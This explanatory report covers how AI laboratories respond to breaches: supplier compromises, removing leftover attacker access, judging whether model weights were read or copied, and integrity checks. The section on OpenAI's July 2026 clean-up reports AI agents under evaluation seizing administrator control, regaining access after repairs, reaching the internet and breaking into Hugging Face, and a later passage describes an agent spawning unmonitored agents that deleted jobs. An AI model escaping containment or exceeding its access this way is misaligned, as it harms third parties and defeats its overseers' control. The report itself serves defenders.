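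Other companies have also had to judge whether new compromises were part of an earlier breach. Vercel, which hosts web applications, suffered a breach in April 2026 that began with an AI tool an employee used. It later learned of more compromised customer accounts, and concluded that these compromises did not appear to be a continuation of the April breach.

In an update on 9 November, Fireworks also expanded its account of the first breach, saying that the intruder had reached account and billing information and, for a limited set of customers, datasets and incomplete model weights. By then the company had replaced credentials and service accounts and removed unnecessary privileges, according to Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers' personal information*. It had also tightened controls on creating new credentials. But Fireworks has not explained how the intruder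 got its internal credentials, so outsiders can't judge whether it has closed that route. Its statement about 25 October covers the customer platform but not the research machines at the cloud provider.

### When the supplier is the way in

Some customers that had given Fireworks access to their data also had to clean up. On 7 October, a day after Fireworks began containment, someone used a supplier employee's login to copy drivers' licence data from a cloud environment that Uber had built for the supplier. Uber's letter to drivers did not name the supplier, but reporters identified it as Fireworks. Uber cut the connection on 9 October, when the supplier told it of the breach. David reports that Uber's own alerts had not fired.

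Notion, which makes software for shared documents, heard from Fireworks on the evening of 2 November and cut Fireworks off the next morning. At first the exposed files seemed to hold only synthetic test data, but by 8 November Notion knew they included customers' AI chats. UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* points out that deleting the stored chats doesn't cancel any token that someone pasted into them.

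The clearest case of re-entry happened at Cursor, a coding-tool company. Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a store of recorded sessions with its AI coding agent. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* describes how attackers used that key to copy the recordings, found credentials in some of them and used those to enter several of Cursor's internal tools. Cursor noticed, revoked the key and replaced the exposed credentials. But the attackers already held another credential, which let them publish to Cursor's marketplace for editor extensions, according to TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato*. On 29 October they used it to release a tampered copy of the extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. The copy stayed up for about 11 hours and reached up to 5,000 users. Cursor shut the marketplace down and rebuilt it before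 reopening it, according to CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension*. It detected the last malicious activity on 1 November.

The tampered extension then tried to give the attackers lasting access to each user's computer. It added their SSH key to the list of accepted keys and installed start-up scripts outside the extension's own folder, according to Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026). Remote access failed on many machines because of coding errors and a need for administrator rights, but the keys and scripts were still there and could remain after users uninstalled the extension. Cursor advised users to disconnect a suspect machine, run a repair script, rebuild the machine if they couldn't be sure it was clean, and replace their credentials from a different, trusted device.

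A laboratory can prepare for this by listing every credential a supplier holds and keeping its own logs of what each one does. The early signs may be faint. Wiz traced two keys stolen through the October breaches, and in both cases the thief tested the key within 30 minutes with a single request from a home internet address. One key then received between 14 and 120 requests a day until the fourth day, when the thief made about 800,000 in 30 hours. An alert for any use from an unfamiliar address could have caught the test, while an alert for heavy spending would have missed the first three days.

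When a supplier reports a breach, the laboratory has to revoke the old key at the service that issued it. According to SecurityWeek, Braintrust, which stored customers' keys for AI services, advised customers after a breach to delete or revoke the old keys, enter new ones and check the timestamps. A new timestamp at Braintrust confirms that the customer has stored a new key there, but only the AI service that issued the old key can confirm that it no longer works.

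### A second phishing

An attacker who has read Ruth's email knows her manager's name, her projects and how her colleagues write. They may also know about the investigation, and could send staff a message asking them to reset their passwords because of the recent incident, which would look normal that week. Even stolen contact details are useful to an attacker. In November 2025 an attacker took names and email addresses of OpenAI customers from Mixpanel, an analytics supplier. OpenAI reported that the attacker got no passwords or API keys. But ITPro's *OpenAI hailed for 'swift move' in terminating Mixpanel ties after data breach* quotes a security adviser warning that attackers could combine such details to write convincing messages.

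Responders look for a second attempt by searching the email logs for everyone who received the original message or a similar one, then checking those people's sign-ins for new devices and locations. Ruth and her closest colleagues should get passkeys or hardware keys before anyone else. The help desk also needs a rule against resetting a login based only on a phone call, since a caller who knows this much about Ruth can easily impersonate her.

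### Searching for what the attacker left

The laboratory first copies its logs and the disks of affected machines to storage the attacker can't reach. If staff delete a suspicious account before saving its history, they may lose the evidence of how it was used.

Next, the laboratory chooses a trusted state from before the first exposure. If the theft happened on Monday morning, it can use Sunday night's backup of accounts and permissions. If no backup is old enough, staff can reconstruct what should exist from the payroll list, approved change requests and the reviewed files that define the laboratory's systems.

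An engineer on a clean machine then exports the current state, including every account, role, login method, accepted key, app permission, mail-forwarding rule, scheduled job, build definition and firewall rule. A program compares it with the trusted state and lists everything added, changed or removed. Removals are easy to overlook, but an attacker who switches off an alert, or cuts the time logs are kept from a year to a day, makes their return harder to notice.

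Someone has to explain every difference on the list. Most match an approved request, and for the rest a responder asks the person whose name is on the change. The responder should ask in person or by phone, because the attacker could be reading Ruth's chat or even answering it. If Ruth says she added no passkey at 11:20 on Monday, the laboratory has found a way for the attacker to get back in. A difference still needs explaining if its name looks familiar, because attackers can choose names that blend in. The key that the tampered Claude Code extension installed was labeled "svc-telemetry", which an engineer could easily take for part of a monitoring tool.

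The older the trusted state, the more changes a laboratory has to check. Suppose it makes 400 such changes a day and can match 95% of them to approved requests. That leaves 20 a day to check by hand, which adds up to 280 over 14 days, the median dwell time in Mandiant's 2025 cases, and 2,440 over 122 days, the median for espionage. A laboratory that records the reason for each change as it happens can finish the search in days even when the intrusion is old, because it doesn't have to rely on engineers remembering what they did four months ago.

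Staff rebuild whatever nobody can explain. They erase a machine and reinstall it from a known source, and they recreate a build system from reviewed files. Rebuilding removes even what the responders missed, which cleaning would leave in place. Staff should then repeat the comparison, using the rebuilt state as the new reference. If a deleted account or job reappears, something they haven't found is putting it back.

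The method can't detect a weakness that was already in the trusted state. If the attacker came in through a flaw in a service, restoring the service to that state can also restore the flaw.

### OpenAI's clean-up in July 2026

OpenAI twice had to remove its own AI agents from its research environment that month after they broke in. It was evaluating the agents for hacking ability, and the same events led to the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report gives the times in UTC.

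On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal service that stores software packages. They took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt service came online at 01:16 on 6 July. It blocked the known flaw, and new research jobs no longer received a shared credential. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the service failed that afternoon, so the repair seemed to be working. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online, agents reached the public internet again.

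On 13 July agents regained administrator access to the rebuilt service. OpenAI detected the renewed activity only on 19 July, when a monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03. The same day, agents in a separate evaluation also regained administrator access by using signing-key material left over from earlier activity.

These recurrences had different causes. The repair of 6 July dealt with the flaw OpenAI knew about, but the same software had another that nobody had yet discovered. Comparison with an earlier state would not have revealed it. The leftover key material probably dated from 13 July, when agents copied the service's signing key, and it then remained in the rebuilt service for six days. A search of the service's contents for anything unexplained might have found it.

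Responders began stopping the evaluations at 17:37 on 19 July, five and a half hours after the alert. In the first hours of 20 July they disabled 311 repositories in the package service, shut down six pods (the units in which Kubernetes runs programs) that the agents had created, and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had also created. The responders also reinstalled the machines they knew were compromised and started rebuilding the whole cluster, including its database and storage.

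Deleting 22 accounts would not have been enough while the copied signing key still worked. OpenAI went further than it had two weeks earlier, first blocking all outbound network access from these research jobs and later removing the package service from that environment. Once the service was gone, nobody could use a copied key or another undiscovered flaw in the service there.

The models were also hard to account for. By 23 July staff had reported that every job using the affected family of models was shut down. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it. Yet on 29 July it shut down one more checkpoint from the same family, which had been running with little traffic. A company that relies on its teams to report what they have switched off will miss a job that everyone has forgotten. It can catch such a job by comparing the reports with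 a list of the models loaded on its machines.

OpenAI chose when to restart the evaluations on 7 July, and could have waited until it had removed the package service or tested it much harder. A laboratory facing a human thief would lack this advantage, because the thief decides when to come back.

### Evict at once, or watch first?

OpenAI could have stopped the agents earlier. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. The staff on call traced the activity to an evaluation and advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents still had administrator access when the service failed late on 4 July. That delay was unplanned, but responders sometimes leave an intruder in place deliberately to learn how many ways in the intruder has.

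*Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity* (2020), a joint advisory from the cybersecurity agencies of five countries, lists resetting credentials too early among responders' common mistakes. An attacker probably holds several credentials and can switch to another or create new ones. The reset therefore alerts the attacker, and the defenders lose track of what the attacker is doing. Blocking the attacker's known IP addresses too soon causes the same problem. The argument for waiting is strongest against a spy who has been inside for months and may have many ways back in.

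Watching an attacker before acting gives the attacker time to compromise more systems, as the US standards agency NIST warned in its 2012 *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide*. The guide added that an organisation may be liable if it knowingly lets a compromise continue and the attacker uses its machines against others. An AI laboratory has a further reason to act at once, because it can't take back a model that an attacker has copied.

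By a rough calculation, watching an attacker before evicting them is worthwhile only if the reduction in the chance of missing a way back, multiplied by the harm a return would do, is greater than the chance that the attacker copies the weights during the watch, multiplied by the harm of that theft. For example, if two days of watching would cut the chance of missing a way back from 40% to 15%, and a return would do a tenth as much harm as losing the weights, watching is worthwhile only if the chance of losing the weights in those two days is below 2.5%.

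No laboratory will know these numbers precisely, but it can make *w* smaller. It can immediately cut every suspect account off from checkpoint storage and block large transfers out of that network, while it watches the attacker in email and chat for a limited time. The attacker may notice, so the responders must be ready to evict within minutes. They should set the end of the watch in advance and agree on what would end it sooner, such as an attempt to reach the training cluster. When the watch ends, they use one operation to remove everything they have found, and coordinate it by phone or on a separate system the attacker can't read.

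For Ruth's laboratory, it is better to evict the attacker immediately. The attacker has had one day and one employee's session, so there are few places to search and probably few ways back in to find. Ruth's SSH key opens the training cluster, and nobody yet knows whether the attacker has a copy.

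## How can a laboratory tell whether model weights were reached?

Once Ruth's laboratory has removed the attacker, it has to work out what they took. It can treat every exposed key and password as stolen and replace them all, but it can't replace model weights. If it assumes the weights were stolen, it may warn its government and customers about a theft that never happened.

Companies often report that an intruder did or didn't "access" model weights. The word could mean that the intruder had permission to open the weights, entered the system that stores them, read the files, or sent a copy out. Each of these needs different evidence.

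| Finding | Where the evidence is | What would rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker could have reached the weights | Permission records, which list who and what may read checkpoint storage | No credential within the attacker's reach carried that permission |
| The attacker reached the storage | Login logs and cluster logs | A complete log with no unexplained session or job |
| The attacker read the files | File-read logs, which give the file, the account and the time | A complete log in which every read belongs to a known job or person |
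| The attacker sent the files out | Egress records, which measure the data leaving a network | Measurements on every route out, with totals too small for a copy |

The laboratory should check permission records first because they can end the inquiry within hours. It should use the permissions in force at the time of the theft, since responders have probably changed them. It should also follow indirect permissions. For instance, Ruth's account can't open checkpoint storage, but the jobs she submits run under a service account that can, so anyone who can submit a job as Ruth can reach the weights.

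The search has to cover every copy of the weights. *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, mentions that researchers at AI developers sometimes still keep weights on their own laptops, where the storage system's permissions and logs don't apply.

An attacker can use a model without reaching its weights. In April 2026, contractors at Anthropic's data suppliers obtained an API key and used several models, including the restricted Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. The key only let them send requests and receive answers, while the weights stayed on Anthropic's servers. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the security blog ai.rud.is's summary of the company's report, says Anthropic contained the misuse within 90 minutes of learning of it and found that nobody had accessed weights.

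### When nobody recorded the reads

The main cloud services record administrative actions automatically, such as creating an account or changing a permission. They don't automatically record each time someone reads a stored file, because busy customers make enormous numbers of reads and would have to pay to keep the records. The providers' documentation describes these defaults:

| Cloud service | Administrative actions | Reads of stored files |
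|---|---|---|
| AWS | On, kept for 90 days | Off until an administrator turns on "data events" or server access logs |
| Google Cloud | On, kept for 400 days | Off for file storage until an administrator turns on Data Access logs, which then last 30 days unless someone extends them |
| Microsoft Azure | On, kept for 90 days | Off until an administrator creates a diagnostic setting for the storage account |

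Even a log that was on before the theft may have expired, since the median dwell time in Mandiant's espionage cases was 122 days.

A search for reads of a checkpoint will return an empty list if nobody read the file or if the log was off. The laboratory therefore has to establish that the log was working before it can count an empty list as a "no". Otherwise, it should write "unknown". It can test the log by deliberately reading a checkpoint and seeing whether the read appears. It can also check the record of administrative actions, which should show whether anyone switched logging off during the incident. AWS delivers its server access logs only on a best-effort basis, so even a working log can have gaps.

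Cloud logs also miss reads inside the cluster. Training jobs often save recent checkpoints to a fast disk shared by many machines, most of which run Linux, and Linux doesn't record file reads unless an administrator turns that on. A running model's weights are also in the memory of the machines that run it. An intruder with administrator control of one of those machines could copy the weights held there without touching checkpoint storage.

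Other records can sometimes help when file reads weren't logged. If a laboratory encrypts its AWS storage with a key from Amazon's key-management service, AWS normally logs requests to use that key, even if it isn't logging file reads. These entries can show that an account decrypted something in a storage area, though some cost-saving settings make them much less detailed. The cloud bill is another source, because providers charge for data that leaves their cloud. But at AWS's long-standing list price of about nine cents a gigabyte, sending out a terabyte costs around $90, which nobody would notice on a large laboratory's bill unless they were looking for it.

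According to ai.rud.is's account of Anthropic's August report, an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, also unmonitored, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but acknowledges that it can't confirm this without a record. If the agent had only read files, there would have been no missing jobs to alert staff.

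A different gap at Anthropic turned out better because the company had kept raw records, which let a laboratory investigate questions it didn't think to ask at the time. Anthropic's filters against biological-weapons requests were off for its contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026, an episode that The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes as the most serious matter in the report. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the log of what they would have caught. But Anthropic still had the transcripts, so it ran a new filter over them and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

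Some monitoring covers only a sample of activity, so it can't rule out that the weights were reached either. One of Anthropic's internal monitors examined 0.2% of a category of AI traffic. If the sampling is random, a monitor at that rate has about an 82% chance of missing all of 100 suspicious requests.

### Watching the training cluster

A laboratory with good read logs will see thousands of legitimate reads a day, because training jobs reload their last checkpoint after a crash and test jobs load finished ones. The most useful check is to match each read to a job and each job to a person who remembers submitting it. Investigators can then look into any read without a job and any job that nobody recognises.

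To make that match, the scheduler has to record who submitted each job, from which machine, with what code and under which service account. It should also record how heavily each job used the processors. A job that only copies files reads a terabyte and computes almost nothing, so it stands out from real training even if it has an ordinary name.

Service accounts are easier to watch than people because they do the same few things every day. An alarm should go off if a service account logs in from a new machine, opens another team's checkpoints or lists storage it has never used. The time of day is less useful because training runs all night, but a manual login at four in the morning is still worth checking by phone.

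A checkpoint copied to a scratch disk or a new storage area may lose the permissions and logging of the original, so each new copy needs its own alarm. After the July 2026 incident, OpenAI moved the affected family of models to restricted storage, deleted the available copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. Removing those copies also left fewer places to watch.

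Decoys can catch an intruder who is exploring. A laboratory can create a checkpoint folder that no job uses, or leave a dummy key in a code repository, and set an alarm for any use of either. False alarms are rare because nobody has a legitimate reason to touch the decoys. Backup programs and AI agents that search widely can cause false alarms, but if the laboratory exempts their accounts, a thief using one of them will not set off the alarm.

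If no decoy has set off an alarm, that is only weak evidence that the attacker didn't reach the weights. If storage contains 200 folders, five of them decoys, an attacker who opens 20 at random has about a 41% chance of opening at least one decoy. An attacker who has learned from Ruth's email which model they want can go straight to it, with almost no chance of setting off the alarm.

All these records should go within seconds to storage that the cluster's administrators can't edit, under a separate account with separate logins. An intruder who takes over a machine can stop it from sending more records but can't remove the ones already sent. The laboratory also needs an alarm for any machine that stops sending records.

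Staff can test the whole monitoring system by copying a dummy file the size of a checkpoint and checking whether anyone contacts them about it. Outsiders may find more weaknesses than staff do. A staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents in early 2026 and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

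### Limits on readers and bandwidth

Investigators have less to search if few people can read the weights and little data can leave the network. Anthropic listed ten controls on its weights in its February 2026 risk report, and several of them would also help after a theft.

One rule requires a second employee to approve each request for access to weights, so a read without a matching approval is suspicious. Anthropic also lets only company-managed devices log in to systems that hold weights, and rejects operations on sensitive resources from outside approved networks. At a laboratory with these rules, an attacker who copied Ruth's key to their own computer would fail to get in. If the laboratory logged the refusal, it would learn that someone had the key. The rules would help much less if the attacker were working through malware on Ruth's own laptop, which is an approved device on an approved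 network.

Other controls limit the time and routes available to a thief. Privileged cloud users have to log in again every hour. Technical rules stop anyone from writing weights to storage outside the company's control, and limits on outbound bandwidth make copying multi-terabyte files slower and easier to notice.

According to ai.rud.is, the August report lists the same ten controls but withholds caveats on six of them, without identifying which. There are good reasons not to publish weaknesses, but as a result an outsider can't tell whether, for example, the bandwidth limit covers every route out.

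### How long a copy takes to leave

The time needed to send a file is

T = 8S / B

where *T* is the time in seconds, *S* is the size in bytes and *B* is the speed in bits per second. The 8 is there because a byte has eight bits. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte. At 1 gigabit per second it takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours, to leave. At 10 megabits per second it takes about 9.3 days.

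| Size of copy | 10 megabits/s | 100 megabits/s | 1 gigabit/s | 10 gigabits/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 gigabytes | 2.3 days | 5.6 hours | 33 minutes | 3.3 minutes |
| 1 terabyte | 9.3 days | 22 hours | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 4 terabytes | 37 days | 3.7 days | 8.9 hours | 53 minutes |

An alarm protects the weights only if someone can act on it before the transfer finishes. Suppose an alarm goes off once a thief has copied 100 gigabytes of a one-terabyte model, and responders need an hour to cut the connection. At 10 gigabits per second, the thief has the whole model 12 minutes after the alarm. At 1 gigabit per second, the thief gets 550 gigabytes before the connection is cut, and at 100 megabits per second, 145 gigabytes. Half a model normally won't run, but a thief who gets back in can copy the rest.

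The limit has to apply to the network's total traffic. If each machine may send 10 megabits per second, an intruder who controls 100 machines can send a gigabit per second.

These calculations depend on the size of the stolen file, which the thief can reduce. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 shrinks a one-terabyte file to 250 gigabytes, usually with a modest loss in the model's quality. Some valuable files are already small. A company that adapts an openly available model may store its changes in a separate file of less than a gigabyte, and a thief who takes that file can legally download the rest of the model.

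A patient thief can also stay below the alarm threshold. If the threshold is 10 gigabytes a day, someone who sends slightly less can take about 1.2 terabytes over 122 days. Laboratories can counter this by keeping running totals for months as well as days. Even so, 10 gigabytes a day would be very hard to spot on a network that normally sends out 50 terabytes a day, because it is only 0.02% of the traffic. Weights are therefore much easier to guard in a separate network that normally sends out almost nothing.

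Copying inside the same cloud is the most serious weakness in the bandwidth argument. If a thief copies a checkpoint to storage rented from the same provider, the data travels over the provider's internal network. It may move far faster than the laboratory's internet connection allows, and the laboratory's own network equipment may not detect it. Any evidence would be in the storage service's read log or in a permission change that gave an outside account access. A laboratory that relies on a bandwidth limit also needs a rule like Anthropic's against writing weights to outside storage.

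Suppose the login log at Ruth's laboratory shows that someone used her SSH key to enter the training cluster at 23:40 on Monday, when she was asleep. Responders closed the connection ten hours later. The read log for checkpoint storage was on and shows no unexplained reads, but a recent one-terabyte checkpoint was on the shared disk, which has no read log. The laboratory knows that the attacker reached the system that holds the weights and could have read them, but not whether the attacker did.

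The bandwidth limit can partly establish whether the weights left. If all outbound traffic from the cluster is limited to 50 megabits per second, at most 225 gigabytes could have gone out in ten hours. That rules out the full checkpoint and, narrowly, a compressed copy of 250 gigabytes. If the attacker had logged in an hour and ten minutes earlier, the compressed copy could have gone out.

Actual measurements would be much stronger evidence. If the network equipment recorded only 6 gigabytes leaving in those ten hours, all to known software sites, and the cloud provider's records show no copy to another account, the laboratory can be fairly confident that no complete copy left, although it can't rule out that someone read the file.

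### What Hugging Face could reconstruct

Hugging Face faced a much larger set of records in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports a log of more than 17,000 events. AI-assisted monitoring had detected the intrusion by connecting separate warning signs. The company then used AI agents to rebuild the timeline from the log, list the credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

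Responders first tried leading commercial models, which run on the providers' servers. But the log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator's requests from an attacker's. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model with freely downloadable weights, and ran it on its own machines, so the stolen credentials in the log never left the company's systems. Hugging Face advises others to choose and test such a model before they need one.

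The reconstruction was fast, but it may be incomplete. The post describes tens of thousands of automated actions but 17,000 logged events. One event may cover several actions, or some actions may not have been logged. An AI model can also misread a log, so an engineer should check the model's main conclusions against the original entries.

OpenAI published its own account in August, so Hugging Face's report could be compared with OpenAI's records of what its agents did. Victims can almost never make such a comparison. Hugging Face had reported access to "a limited set of internal datasets" and several credentials, and movement into several internal clusters. OpenAI's records show that its agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the machines that process datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. They had administrator-level access to one cluster and could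 create programs with high privileges in another. The credentials they collected included some for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts and internal messaging. The agents also changed a private code repository and proposed merging the change, but it never reached a release.

Hugging Face's July post and OpenAI's report don't contradict each other. Hugging Face published within days, while it was still checking whether the intrusion affected customers' data. OpenAI later reported that an agent downloaded a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account on 12 July. A reader of the July post would have had little idea that private code was among the losses, so a first account is best read as a minimum of what was taken.

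The investigators connected the two sets of records on 20 July. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. OpenAI's server name also appeared in Hugging Face's investigation.

Bandwidth limits can't protect files as small as the 731-megabyte one, which an attacker could copy out in about six seconds at 1 gigabit per second, or in under ten minutes at 10 megabits per second. Training code and research notes can be smaller still. In a later report on protecting the techniques behind AI progress, RAND, a US research organisation, notes that these techniques are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, which makes them far harder to contain than weights. Even if a laboratory can show that its weights weren't taken in a break-in, the attackers may have taken the methods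 it used to train them.

### If the attacker is a state

So far the evidence has come from logs that an attacker couldn't fully control. How safe that assumption is depends on the attacker. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, in a 2024 report for RAND, set out five security levels for model weights according to whom a laboratory could probably stop:

1. Amateurs.
2. Professional criminals who make a moderate effort or don't pick a particular target.
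3. Organised cybercrime groups and insiders.
4. Leading state hackers on a routine operation.
5. The most capable states, when the theft is a top priority.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, the security company Irregular's summary of a report its chief executive co-wrote, counts 38 distinct ways to attack weights. Some, such as physical access to the machines, leave no record in storage logs.

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. The ratings came from two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify them (Daily Sabah, *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, said on the record that neither was fully at level 3 (Free Press Journal, 2026). In response, Anthropic called for more investment in defences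 against state-backed attackers, and OpenAI said it protected its models with several layers of defence (ProtoThema, *No one is safe*, 2026).

Anthropic's documents make the rating easier to believe. The February report says its protections are meant to stop most criminals, activists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or state attackers with new techniques. The August report repeats this and adds that no leading AI developer can yet stop such attackers. Anthropic also expects the problem to get harder as laboratories add computing sites with uneven security and as other ways of copying a model become more difficult.

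A laboratory at level 3 can put considerable trust in a clean log if the intruder was an ordinary criminal. It should trust the log much less if the intruder was a state, because an attacker who can take over machines unnoticed may also control what they record. Storing logs separately protects records that have already arrived, but a compromised machine can still send false records or omit the record of someone reading the weights.

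A clean log is weaker evidence that the weights weren't copied when the intruder is better at evading the logs. Suppose, in this invented example, that intruders copied the weights in 10 of 100 break-ins, and that the logs never show a theft that didn't happen. If the intruders are criminals who evade the logs in one theft out of 20, about 0.6% of the clean results conceal a theft. If they are state hackers who evade the logs in 12 thefts out of 20, about 6% do. No laboratory knows the true rate for state hackers.

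The best remedy is to compare records that one intruder is unlikely to control all at once. Network equipment outside the cluster can count bytes regardless of what the cluster's machines report, and the cloud provider keeps records that its customer can't edit. A state may be able to compromise several of these sources, but to avoid detection it would have to make all the records consistent.

Better hardware would reduce the reliance on logs. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks the field's most important tasks, based on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts. Its fourth priority is confidential computing, which uses processors that protect weights even while a model runs, and its eighth is a tamper-resistant device for holding weights. Some of the researchers disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security. Gekker and colleagues also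 want governments to share classified warnings with laboratories, since an intelligence agency may learn of a theft that left no trace in the victim's records.

A first set of requirements for level 5, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared in 2026. It describes the attackers it is meant to stop as having expertise years ahead of what is publicly known. No laboratory has shown that it meets the standard. Rosen told the Financial Times that stronger isolation and tighter limits on staff access could slow model development.

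### Has anyone stolen a closed model?

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. No confirmed theft of a leading laboratory's closed model appears to have become public since. In the nearest case, an intruder at Fireworks AI reached incomplete model weights for a limited set of customers in October 2026.

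Smaller developers' weights have leaked, though. In October 2022 NovelAI, which sells AI-generated stories and images, confirmed a break-in after copies of its image models appeared online. In January 2024 Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that an employee of a customer had leaked an older model that Mistral had shared with early users. Neither case involved a leading laboratory's best model.

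No theft from a leading laboratory has been confirmed, but that is weak evidence that none has happened. SecurityWeek pointed out in 2024 that a skilled intruder can copy weights and leave without altering the original, so the owner may never know. The NovelAI and Mistral files came to light because someone posted them online. A state that wanted a model for its own use would have no reason to post it.

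## How can a laboratory tell whether anything was changed?

Removing an attacker does not undo their changes. Suppose the person who used Ruth's SSH key on Monday night edited a checkpoint. Disabling the key leaves the edited file on the shared disk, and the next job to load it will continue training from the altered weights.

Altered tools do more lasting damage than altered files. According to the SLSA project, which publishes security levels for making software, the attackers in the 2020 SolarWinds attack installed a program on the company's build platform that added malicious behaviour during each build. A programmer reviewing the source code would have found nothing wrong, because the malicious behaviour was added later.

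| What the attacker altered | Possible harm | How to check it | What to do if in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | A weakness in every later release | Review each change since the last trusted version | Go back to that version |
| Build system | Malicious software from clean code | Build the same code on a separate clean machine and compare | Reinstall from reviewed files |
| Training data | A model that learns a hidden behaviour | Compare each file's hash with an earlier record | Restore an older copy |
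| Evaluation results | A model that failed a safety test appears to pass | Compare the scores with the model's original answers | Run the tests again |
| Checkpoint | An altered model | Compare its hash with the one recorded when it was saved | Resume from an older checkpoint |

A laboratory relies on evaluation results to decide whether to release a model, so an attacker who changes a score can do harm without altering the model. These results are easy to overlook because they are only numbers in a database.

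### Comparing files with an earlier record

A cryptographic hash is a short string that a program computes from a file. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows how to make two files with the same hash under a modern method such as SHA-256. An engineer can check a one-terabyte checkpoint by computing its hash again and comparing the 64 characters with the original hash. This takes a little over eight minutes at a reading speed of 2 gigabytes per second.

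The laboratory must have recorded the original hash before the first exposure and stored it out of the attacker's reach, because anyone who can replace a checkpoint can probably also replace a hash stored beside it. A matching hash then shows that the file hasn't changed since it was hashed, but not that it was good to begin with. If the laboratory downloaded poisoned web pages in January and hashed them the same day, the hashes will still match.

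Checkpoints saved during the break-in are harder to check because they have no hash from before it. A training job can compute a hash while the weights are still in memory and send it to separate storage, to be checked when the file is next loaded. This would reveal an edit to the file on disk, but not a change by an attacker who controlled the training machine and altered the weights before the job computed the hash.

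The laboratory cannot check for changes simply by recreating the checkpoint and comparing hashes. Large training runs rarely give identical results twice, because many processors add numbers in an order that varies between runs, which slightly changes the rounding.

### What a signature adds

A digital signature lets someone check a list of hashes without having kept their own copy. OpenSSF, an industry group for open-source security, publishes a standard for signing models. The signing program lists every file in the bundle with its hash, then signs the list with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the list is unchanged, then recompute the hashes and compare them with the list. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue this way. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* presents a free tool that also checks who signed, so a valid signature from the wrong person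 fails the check.

The list has to include the templates and configuration files that accompany a model, which developers often edit after signing the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through these files and explains that signing the whole bundle and checking it when the model runs prevents the attack. Few companies have automated that check. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that verifying a model as a server downloads it is still a manual step.

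Even a complete signature covers only the finished files, not the training data or the machines used to build them, as *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out. If an attacker alters a checkpoint on Monday and the laboratory signs it on Tuesday, the signature will be valid. For this reason, *Sentry* (2025) calls for checks at every stage from dataset to deployment.

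If the attacker has the signing key, a valid signature doesn't show that a checkpoint is unchanged. The attacker can alter the checkpoint, make a new list of hashes and sign it, and the altered checkpoint will pass the hash and signature checks. They can usually backdate the signature too. The laboratory then needs a separate record of what it really signed.

Sigstore provides such a record and avoids long-lived keys that a thief could steal. According to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026), the signer logs in, receives a certificate that soon expires, and signs the file. The signature then goes into a public log, which the owner can search for signatures they didn't make.

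The TanStack attackers of May 2026 got past this system too. They took the identity token of a genuine release job while it was running and used it to sign their packages. SLSA (2026) reports that the packages carried valid records naming the correct repository and build process, so a customer who checked them would have found nothing wrong. However, both release jobs had ended in failure, even though packages were published while they ran. An alert for packages published during a failed job could have shortened the attack by hours.

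SLSA attributes the problem to the build platform, which let one job contaminate files that another would use and let the code being built access the signing identity. SLSA's third security level forbids both. SLSA also recommends that an independent party build the software from the same source. If the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always produces the same file, a tampered package will differ from the independent one.

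A false release of Mistral's software in the same campaign was much easier to recognise. Mistral (2026) traces its part of the attack to an infected developer device. The altered Python package was online for about three hours and stole credentials from Linux machines that loaded it. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mistralai package* (2026) notes that Mistral's repository had no version tag, code change or release job matching the package. Anyone who compared the package with the repository could have seen that the release was false.

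### Reviewing every change

Grafana Labs, which makes software for monitoring computer systems, had to review its code after the TanStack malware reached its build machines on 11 May. According to its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026), the company missed one credential when it replaced the others. The attacker used that credential to make their first malicious code change on 14 May, and Grafana suspended the last of the connected applications late on 16 May.

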